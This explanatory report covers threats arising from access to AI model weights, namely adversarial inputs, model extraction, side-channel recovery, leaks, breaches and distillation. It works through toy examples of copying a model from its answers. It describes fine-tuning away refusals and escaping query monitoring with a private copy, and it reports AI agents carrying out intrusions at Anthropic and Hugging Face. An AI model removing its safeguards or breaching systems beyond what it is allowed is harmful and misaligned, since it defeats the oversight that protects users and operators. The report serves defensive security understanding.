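# Security threats from knowledge of an AI model's architecture and weights in healthcare, defence and business

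## What architecture and weights are, and what knowing them adds

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a scan, a sentence or a bank transaction, into an output, such as a diagnosis, a reply or a fraud score. Its architecture and weights determine what it does. The architecture is the model's design, which consists of its layers of calculation, their sizes and how they connect. The weights are the numbers inside that design, which a computer sets by working through examples. Most users see neither and just send inputs through a website or a hospital's software and read the outputs. Someone who has both can run the model privately, calculate inputs that mislead it, retrain it, search it for traces of the data it learned from, or alter it and pass it on.

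Hospitals, armed forces and companies all run such models, and outsiders obtain them in ways that range from lawful download to theft. Some claims about the consequences are better supported than others. Some describe incidents, in which an attacker did something to a real system. Others describe laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers did something to a model under their own control. The rest are argued possibilities, which follow from how models work but which nobody has yet shown. These are easy to confuse. For example, a successful attack on a public collection of chest X-rays is weak evidence about what criminals do to clinics.

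### A model with four weights

Suppose a clinic uses three measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to decide which patients need a further test. Its model is

probability = σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5)

and the clinic flags any patient whose probability comes out above 0.5. The part in brackets is the score. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where e is about 2.718. A score of 0 gives a probability of exactly 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0.

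A patient with the measurements (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) has a score of 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the clinic flags the patient.

The architecture here is the procedure of multiplying each of three inputs by a number, adding the results and a fixed offset, and applying σ. The weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, along with the offset, −0.5. Somebody who knows only the architecture cannot tell whether a high x₂ makes a patient look sicker or healthier. Large models chain together a huge number of similar calculations and have billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes. Most current general-purpose models share one family of architecture, the transformer, so the broad design is rarely much of a secret, unlike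 the weights.

A gradient lists how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The gradient of the screening model's score is (2, −1, 0.5), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02. σ makes these effects smaller for the probability, whose gradient for this patient is roughly (0.47, −0.24, 0.12). A small change in the first measurement therefore has twice the effect of the same change in the second, in the opposite direction.

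Developers also use gradients to train a model, but they adjust the weights instead of the inputs. If the flagged patient turns out to be healthy, the answer of 0.62 was too high, and the gradient of the error with respect to the weights shows which way to move each one. One small step (a tenth of the gradient, under the usual measure of error for yes-or-no predictions) takes the weights to about 1.96, −1.02, 0.48 and −0.56, and this patient's probability falls from 0.62 to 0.60. Training repeats such steps over many examples. Fine-tuning applies the same steps to a finished model with new data. A second clinic might fine-tune the screening model on its own patients, and somebody retraining a model for a purpose its developer forbids would use the same arithmetic.

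### Levels of access

Someone with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access also includes knowledge of the architecture and weights. The two organisations whose terms most security teams use define this fuller access slightly differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the training data in white-box knowledge, so an attacker who has the whole model but not its data is only a grey-box attacker. *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has a category called "Full AI Model Access" (AML.T0044). It requires complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters (another word for weights) and the classes into which the model sorts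 things, but not the training data. MITRE's definition is more useful here because people who download or steal a model often get the weights without the data.

MITRE also grades each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, which is close to the distinction between possibility, demonstration and incident. It grades Full AI Model Access as Demonstrated, but collecting AI artifacts from public sources, including model parameters, as Realized. This is a little odd, because anyone who downloads a complete model has full access to it, so the grades are best treated as a rough guide.

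Research on auditing gives the clearest account of what each level of access to a model allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts techniques for finding faults in a model by the access they need. The mathematics is the same for an attacker as for an auditor. The table adapts the paper's scheme to attackers, with separate rows for architecture and write permission.

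| What the attacker has | What becomes possible | In the screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (black-box access) | Trying inputs and noting the results; attacking a surrogate, a model of the attacker's own, and hoping for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the target | The attacker sees "flagged", or perhaps 0.62, for each patient submitted |
| Answers and the architecture | Building a surrogate of the same design, which is likely to resemble the target more closely | The attacker knows that the model adds three weighted inputs and an offset, but none of the four numbers |
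| Architecture and weights (white-box access) | Exact gradients; unlimited private tests; searching for training data; fine-tuning a private copy | The attacker can work out any patient's probability with a pocket calculator |
| Permission to write to the weights in use | Changing the answers that everyone else receives; planting a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | Changing the offset from −0.5 to −1.5 takes the patient from 0.62 to 0.38, and the flag disappears |

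A model's architecture often becomes known before its weights, and without any break-in. MITRE observes that organisations commonly train a public architecture on their own data, and their staff then describe the work in papers and on technical blogs. Someone who reads these can build a better surrogate model, but still has to guess at the weights.

Reading a model's weights and changing them are separate capabilities. Someone who copies the clinic's file can change the copy, but that affects the clinic's patients only if the attacker also gets into the clinic's system or persuades the clinic to install the altered version. NIST's taxonomy likewise lists control of the model separately from knowledge of it.

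### What a private copy adds

First, an attacker who has the weights can compute the exact gradient in one pass through the model and back, and use it to work out which small changes to a medical image will alter the diagnosis. An attacker with only black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one input slightly at a time and measuring how the probability changes. For the screening model, this takes four queries, one for the patient's original measurements and one for each changed measurement. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the same method would need more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient. If the service returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", most small changes leave the result the same and the method fails. More sophisticated black-box methods need far fewer queries, but MITRE still rates them as generally less effective than working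 from the weights.

Having a copy of the model also lets an attacker work unobserved. A company that runs a model as a service can log queries, limit their number and close suspicious accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine. The attacker can test thousands of inputs on the copy and send the real system only one that already works. This matters because many defences against black-box attacks depend on noticing the attempts.

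Someone who has a model's weights can also change the model. Developers train many language models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters to catch what slips through. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the director of a research centre at the think tank RAND, said that neither protection works once someone else has the weights, because they can run the model without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune the refusals away. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, notes that nobody can recall the weights after release.

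Access to the model's internals alone gives an attacker only the first of these advantages, while secrecy and lasting control come from having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any computation on the model, including gradients and fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights. An attacker with this access would have exact gradients, but the owner would still have a log of the attacker's activity.

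Vassilev and colleagues call the assumptions behind white-box attacks very strong, and say that researchers study these attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical. That seems right for a model that a bank has trained itself and keeps on its own servers. It is much less convincing where a hospital or a company has built its product on an open-weight model, because an attacker can download that model's weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, conclude from the research literature that open weights can raise the success rate of attacks.

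White-box access has limits, though. A model is only one part of a system, and the rest may stay hidden. For example, the clinic's threshold of 0.5 is set in the surrounding software, not in the four weights. If the clinic raised it to 0.7 without announcing it, the system would no longer flag the example patient, even if an attacker had calculated that it would. The owner may also have fine-tuned the public model, in which case the attacker's copy is similar to the target but not identical. An attacker who knows every weight also still needs a way to get an input into the system.

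### Weights and know-how

Companies also guard algorithmic insight, the know-how for building or training models, which people often lump together with weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, uses the term for new architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning data and techniques for running finished models cheaply, but not for the weights themselves.

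The screening model shows why the two need separate treatment. Suppose its developers found that rescaling the measurements in a particular way made screening far more accurate. They could explain the method in one sentence, and a rival with patient data could use it at once to build a better model. Knowing the method would not help anyone predict what this clinic's model will answer for a given patient. Someone with the four weights could work out the model's answer for any set of measurements, but might learn little about how to build another model.

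Weights sit in files, which an owner can keep on a few guarded servers. Insight is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes by which it can leak. Participants in their workshop pointed out that even the transformer's core attention mechanism was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A stolen weight file can be used immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The insight can then improve every model that person builds, however. Weights and insight are not fully separate, since an unpublished architecture is itself an insight and weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

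### What an attacker gains in each sector

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. An attacker may want to make the model give wrong answers (a breach of integrity), obtain secret information (a breach of privacy) or stop the service from working (a breach of availability). With models that generate text or images, an attacker may also want to use an ability that the developer meant to block (misuse). The relative importance of these threats differs between healthcare, defence and business.

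An attacker in healthcare might want a model to give a particular wrong answer or to reveal patient records. If an insurer pays for treatment when a model finds disease, a dishonest clinic gains by making healthy patients look ill. An applicant for life insurance might want to look healthier than they are. The incentive makes it plausible that someone would use a model's weights to plan such fraud, but neither NIST's taxonomy nor MITRE's description of full model access gives a case of it. Medical models also learn from patient data, and MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* warns that models can leak private training data, which may include information that identifies people. A model with billions of weights has room to memorise such information. MITRE gives the reconstruction of training data from a model's confidence scores its lowest grade, Feasible. The harm from a leak would last,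 however, because a medical history can't be replaced like a stolen bank card.

A military attacker may want to hide something, such as a vehicle, from the other side's detection model in drone footage. A private copy of the model is especially valuable for this because testing in view of the enemy's sensors would reveal the trick. MITRE notes that an adversary can check an attack digitally, carry it out in the physical world later, and use it against many devices that run copies of the same model. On a battlefield this remains a theoretical possibility, and much can go wrong between a digital test and use in the field. An attacker may also want the model's capabilities. A state that obtains an advanced model can use it for planning, intelligence or weapons research without first learning how to build one, and in this case the attacker gains most when the model works as designed.

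Business attackers mostly want money. Nevo cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both estimates for models that newer ones have long overtaken. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief could compete with the developer or stop paying for the service. Copying a model through its answers serves the same ends, and MITRE grades it Realized, so there is stronger evidence for this threat than for health fraud or battlefield concealment. Attackers may also want trade secrets, though their value can fade quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give their owners a lead of only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. Banks and shops also face dishonest customers who, like health fraudsters, want to get one bad transaction past a fraud filter.

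## How outsiders obtain the weights

Deliberate release is the easiest route, because anyone can legally download an open-weight model. Companies such as Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights, often through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets. Google's MedGemma, for instance, is a family of open-weight models for medical text and images. A hospital that builds a product on it can keep only its own fine-tuning secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) leaves public models out of its study of theft because securing a particular copy no longer has any value. This is true for secrecy, but the hospital still has to stop anyone altering its copy.

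### Leaks by recipients

Some developers give their weights only to people they approve. Meta did this in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, without needing to break into Meta, somebody posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies then spread too widely for Meta to recall them.

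RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second, and cites news reports about LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model with strong test results appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy had been compressed by rounding its weights.

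In both cases, each approved recipient held a copy that worked without the developer's help, so secrecy depended on the least careful recipient. A company that sells a diagnostic model to hospitals and installs it on their own servers faces the same risk, because any customer could leak the weights even if the contract forbids it.

### RAND's inventory of thefts

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 routes by which someone might steal weights.

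| Category | Number of routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that its owner has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff; cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting flaws in encryption or login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
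| AI-specific routes | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software; model extraction |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; picking up a chip's emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

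RAND reports that attackers have used the vast majority of these routes in the real world, though against digital systems in general. Its examples include an attack on Google in which hackers gained the ability to alter source code, the Lapsus$ group's theft of source code from Microsoft, and the loss of hacking tools by US intelligence agencies. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but they support an argument by analogy that intruders who can steal Microsoft's source code could probably steal a weight file from a server with similar protection.

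RAND also scored how feasible each route is for different attackers, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when several obstacles remained. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that the attacker will probably get the model. Eight routes looked infeasible for hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorist groups but feasible for better-resourced attackers, such as states.

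RAND assumes that the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost four and a half hours, which gives the owner time to notice. Hospitals and smaller companies may not have this protection, because many models, including many used in medical imaging, are far smaller. DenseNet-121, a common design in chest X-ray research, has about 8 million weights, or 32 megabytes at four bytes each. The same connection carries it in about a quarter of a second, and an employee could attach it to a few emails.

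### Insiders

RAND's experts disagreed about many routes but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The best-known prosecution of an insider at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training and running models. The case did not concern weights, although people often cite it as if it did. US prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

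The documents would help a rival build the machinery for training models, but they would not let anyone run Google's models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that China could steal American models before their release. It gives two examples of security failures at leading developers: the charges against a former Google employee, and a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its AI systems' design. Both are evidence of the loss of know-how. Neither shows that a model was stolen, although it is plausible that such losses could lead to that.

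An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 is even weaker evidence. An engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, and has pleaded not guilty. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), the company found no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A hidden microphone might well pick up executives discussing a new training method, but it would be a poor tool for obtaining weights, which consist of billions of numbers.

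### Intrusion at the developer or its host

At least one intruder has stolen a complete proprietary model. In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells text and image generation, and its image models were soon circulating online. NovelAI is not a frontier developer. It had built the models by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, so only the results of its further training were secret.

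An intrusion at Anthropic, reported in October 2026, did not reach the company's models. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that weights, source code and customers' conversations were unaffected, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards. A company can keep its payroll and its models on entirely separate systems, so the breach is weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to reach.

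Organisations that store or run other people's models are targets too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion in July 2026. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The danger with public models is that an intruder could swap in an altered version that thousands of users then install.

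### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Two breaches in October 2026 exposed some weights. Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs open-weight models for other businesses and provides training tools. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, a reconstruction from the companies' own notices, security engineer David (2026) explains that the intruder had reached secret keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Fireworks initially reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

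On 7 October someone used compromised credentials to open data belonging to Uber. Fireworks, an AI company, told Uber two days later, and Uber cut its connections. The second breach began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data, according to the company's bulletin, quoted in Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, in a report carried by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day it happened and has seen no successful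 intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

Fireworks did not disclose the exposure of weights until 9 November, when its updated bulletin said that the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. The Bloomberg report links this to the early-October breach. If that is right, the attacker used Fireworks' own credentials to reach the weights, and the route through the cloud provider led to other data.

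"Incomplete" could mean that the attacker got only some of the files, or that the models were partway through training. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, describes the weights as unfinished, which suggests the second meaning. A model with missing files may be useless, because a network with missing layers cannot produce sensible answers. A partly trained model usually runs, and one saved near the end of fine-tuning may behave very much like the final version and would make an excellent surrogate for it.

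The attackers may not have cared about the weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models and leaves the victims to pay for the buyers' use, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, with totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. For such a group, working keys are worth more than another company's half-trained model. None of the reports describes anyone using or selling the weights.

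Fireworks' customers reported data breaches. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, found from Uber's filings with US states that the company had notified 149,346 people. The thieves took names, addresses, dates of birth, licence numbers and images of driving licences. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but the intruder used Fireworks' genuine credentials and "no alerts were triggered", according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). Notion, which makes software for organising documents, had used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how its customers use AI. It reported that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Notion could not link most of the transcripts to anyone, according to Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer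 Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

An attacker used stolen credentials against a third customer, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. The records contained further credentials, and Cursor says these led to a tampered software extension, which its marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses.

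A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records through an outside host could lose both the records and the weights in one breach, because the same supplier would hold both. No healthcare customer appears in the accounts of the Fireworks breaches, so this risk is hypothetical, though not remote.

### Whether anyone has stolen a complete frontier model

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported the theft of a complete closed frontier model. LLaMA was among the most capable models of its time, but Meta had already shared it with outside researchers. NovelAI's models were complete and closed, but well short of the frontier. Developers have accused rivals of copying closed models by distillation, which uses the models' answers and does not require their weights.

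The public record, however, is a poor guide to what states have done. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an owner may not notice the theft, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The absence of a known case is therefore decent evidence that no thief has openly sold or published such a model, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has one.

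### Recovery from a device

Frontier models run in data centres, but many smaller models run on phones, scanners and drones, so anyone who has the device also has the weights in some form. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 41% did nothing to protect their models, and fairly simple methods extracted the models from 66% of the protected apps. In the same year, outsiders extracted NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching model, from the company's operating system.

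A manufacturer can encrypt the file, but the chip still has to calculate with the unencrypted weights. When the chip changes a 0 to a 1 or back, a small current flows and produces an electromagnetic field, which an antenna held close to the chip can pick up. The strength of the signal depends partly on the numbers the chip is processing. Engineers call such an unintended source of information a side channel.

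A simplified example shows how a signal can reveal a weight. Suppose a chip multiplies each input by a secret weight, which is a whole number, and the signal grows with the number of 1s in the result's binary form. The attacker supplies the inputs 1, 3 and 5.

| Possible weight | Results | In binary | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 6, 10 | 10, 110, 1010 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 11, 1001, 1111 | 2, 2, 4 |

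If the recorded signal is weak for the first input and equally strong for the other two, the weight is probably 2. If the signal is the same for the first two inputs and rises sharply for the third, the weight is more likely to be 3. A real attack involves far more candidates and a lot of noise, so it needs many recordings. The attacker then picks the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the measurements, and repeats this for other weights. This can reveal the weights without breaking the encryption.

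*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this kind of attack on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in many everyday devices. Graphics processors are harder targets because they carry out many calculations at once and the signals overlap. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless recovered weights from image-recognition networks of realistic design running on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which manufacturers build into robots, cameras and drones. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) targeted a Google chip made specifically for running neural networks and identified the settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. It recovered the architecture but not the weights, though the architecture would still help someone build a surrogate. All three studies are laboratory demonstrations on hardware the researchers controlled.

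RAND's experts differed sharply over how feasible side-channel attacks are. Feasibility depends largely on access to the hardware, which is hard to get in a data centre but much easier with a medical device that anyone can buy, perhaps second-hand. The buyer can open the device, feed it known inputs and spend months taking measurements without the manufacturer noticing. Units with the same software version normally carry the same weights, so a successful attack on one would give white-box access to the model in all the others. An attacker would still need specialist skills, and a surrogate model might serve the same purpose with less effort. Nobody has publicly reported recovering weights from a medical device through a side-channel attack.

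Armed forces cannot control who picks up a drone that comes down in enemy territory. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to find targets, carried a Jetson Orin module. The boards in the BarraCUDA work belong to the same hardware family, which makes that demonstration more relevant to the battlefield than most laboratory results. But the module may not survive the crash, the drone's makers may have set it to erase its keys, and the measurements require a working board that processes many known inputs. Recovering weights from a captured drone therefore remains a theoretical possibility, and the weights would be most useful only until the other side retrained the model in its remaining drones.

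## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker without access to a weight file or a device may still be able to work out a model's weights by asking it questions. Model extraction means reconstructing a model's weights or behaviour from its answers, so it needs only black-box access. A handful of answers is enough to reconstruct a very small model completely.

### Four questions for the screening model

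The clinic's screening model returns a probability, p. The attacker recovers the score behind it by reversing σ, which means calculating the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The attacker then submits data for four invented patients.

| Measurements | Probability | Log-odds | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The offset is −0.5 |
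| (1, 0, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | The first weight is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.182 | −1.5 | The second weight is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | The third weight is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

The example has four unknown numbers and four equations. Copying a model of the same kind with 30 measurements would take 31 queries. Many credit scores and clinical risk scores have this form.

Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places barely helps the clinic, because the attacker still gets 2.01, −1.03, 0.49 and an offset of −0.49. Returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" helps more. The attacker then needs many more queries to find the points where the answer flips, and learns only the ratios between the four numbers, because doubling them all would leave every flag unchanged. But the ratios are enough to predict whom the clinic will flag.

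### Why this fails on large networks

Each weight in the screening model affects the score separately. In a network with many layers, each layer works on the results of the one before, so every answer depends on nearly all the weights and the attacker cannot isolate them one by one.

Researchers have made progress in recovering the weights of networks built on ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network behaves like a weighted sum until one of its ReLUs switches on or off, and the inputs at which a ReLU switches reveal the weights behind it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces this work from attacks on two-layer networks that required gradients to attacks that extracted deeper networks through queries alone.

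Researchers give five reasons why the method does not carry over to commercial language models. These models take tokens as inputs, and an attacker can't change a word by 0.01 as they could a blood-pressure reading. They use functions other than ReLU. They contain components, such as attention, that the method cannot handle. They are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far, and their services return answers with limited precision. A chest X-ray network is an easier target than a language model because it accepts slightly altered pixels and often uses ReLU, but it is still harder to extract than the small, plain networks in this research.

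### The last layer of a commercial language model

Carlini and colleagues did recover one layer, the final one. Before a language model picks its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and the length of this list is the model's hidden width. The final layer turns the list into a much longer list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. In the original LLaMA models, for example, the final layer turned between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers into 32,000 scores.

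The scores therefore cannot vary freely. Suppose a toy model has a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its final layer turns the hidden numbers a and b into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Two prompts might produce the scores (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0). If a third produces (4, 3, 7, 5), it adds no new information, because its scores are the sum of the first two sets. Every later answer will be a weighted sum of those two sets, so an attacker who counts the independent answers gets two, which is the hidden width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width.

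The same answers let the attacker recover the final layer itself, but only multiplied by an unknown square grid of numbers. For example, if the toy model's developer doubled every weight in the final layer and halved a and b, the scores would stay the same, so an outsider could not tell the two versions apart.

Commercial services did not return all the scores. OpenAI's showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise chosen tokens in the ranking. The researchers could therefore move every token in the vocabulary into the top five, a few at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

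| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers chose not to extract the layer from the models for which the table gives an estimate, to keep those weights secure. Before publishing, they warned the providers they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model had the same weakness, then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

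This was a laboratory demonstration, although the researchers ran it on live services, and it recovered only a small share of a model's weights. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of knowing the layer, and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. The width does give some indication of a model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

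The last layer matters much more when the other layers are public. A hospital might add a new final layer to an open-weight model and train only that layer on its own patients' data. An attacker who downloads the public part can calculate exactly what goes into the final layer, which leaves the four-query problem with more unknowns. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues demonstrated this attack on language models in 2021. If the hospital fine-tunes every layer, the attacker can no longer use the public weights to calculate those inputs exactly.

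### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, but it recovers none of the original's weights. Suppose a rival submits data on 5,000 patients to the clinic's model and uses the answers to train a decision tree, a model that sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree would flag mostly the same patients, but it would not contain the clinic model's weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. The rival would know everything about the tree but still have only black-box access to the clinic's model. The rival could use the tree as a surrogate for planning attacks, but those attacks might not transfer to the clinic's model.

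With language models, the copier collects answers to a large number of prompts and fine-tunes another model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are especially useful, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result. The copier can also have the original model grade the new model's answers, then train the new model to earn higher grades.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. US politicians and companies often call this "model theft" or "model extraction". In the cases that follow, nobody has accused the copiers of taking the weights, though both terms make it sound as if somebody did.

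### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to distil American models. Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three.

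Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it described resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies using internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

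This is fairly good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale, though it comes from a competitor that campaigns for restrictions on chip exports to China. It is much weaker evidence of how far the answers improved the companies' models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular developer.

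On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He named no companies in the memorandum, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). China's embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", Newsday reported.

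In a June letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for the largest distillation campaign against it so far. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In July Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

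Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xia's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but weaker against the more modest claim that Moonshot used some of those answers in the last stage of fine-tuning, which can take days.

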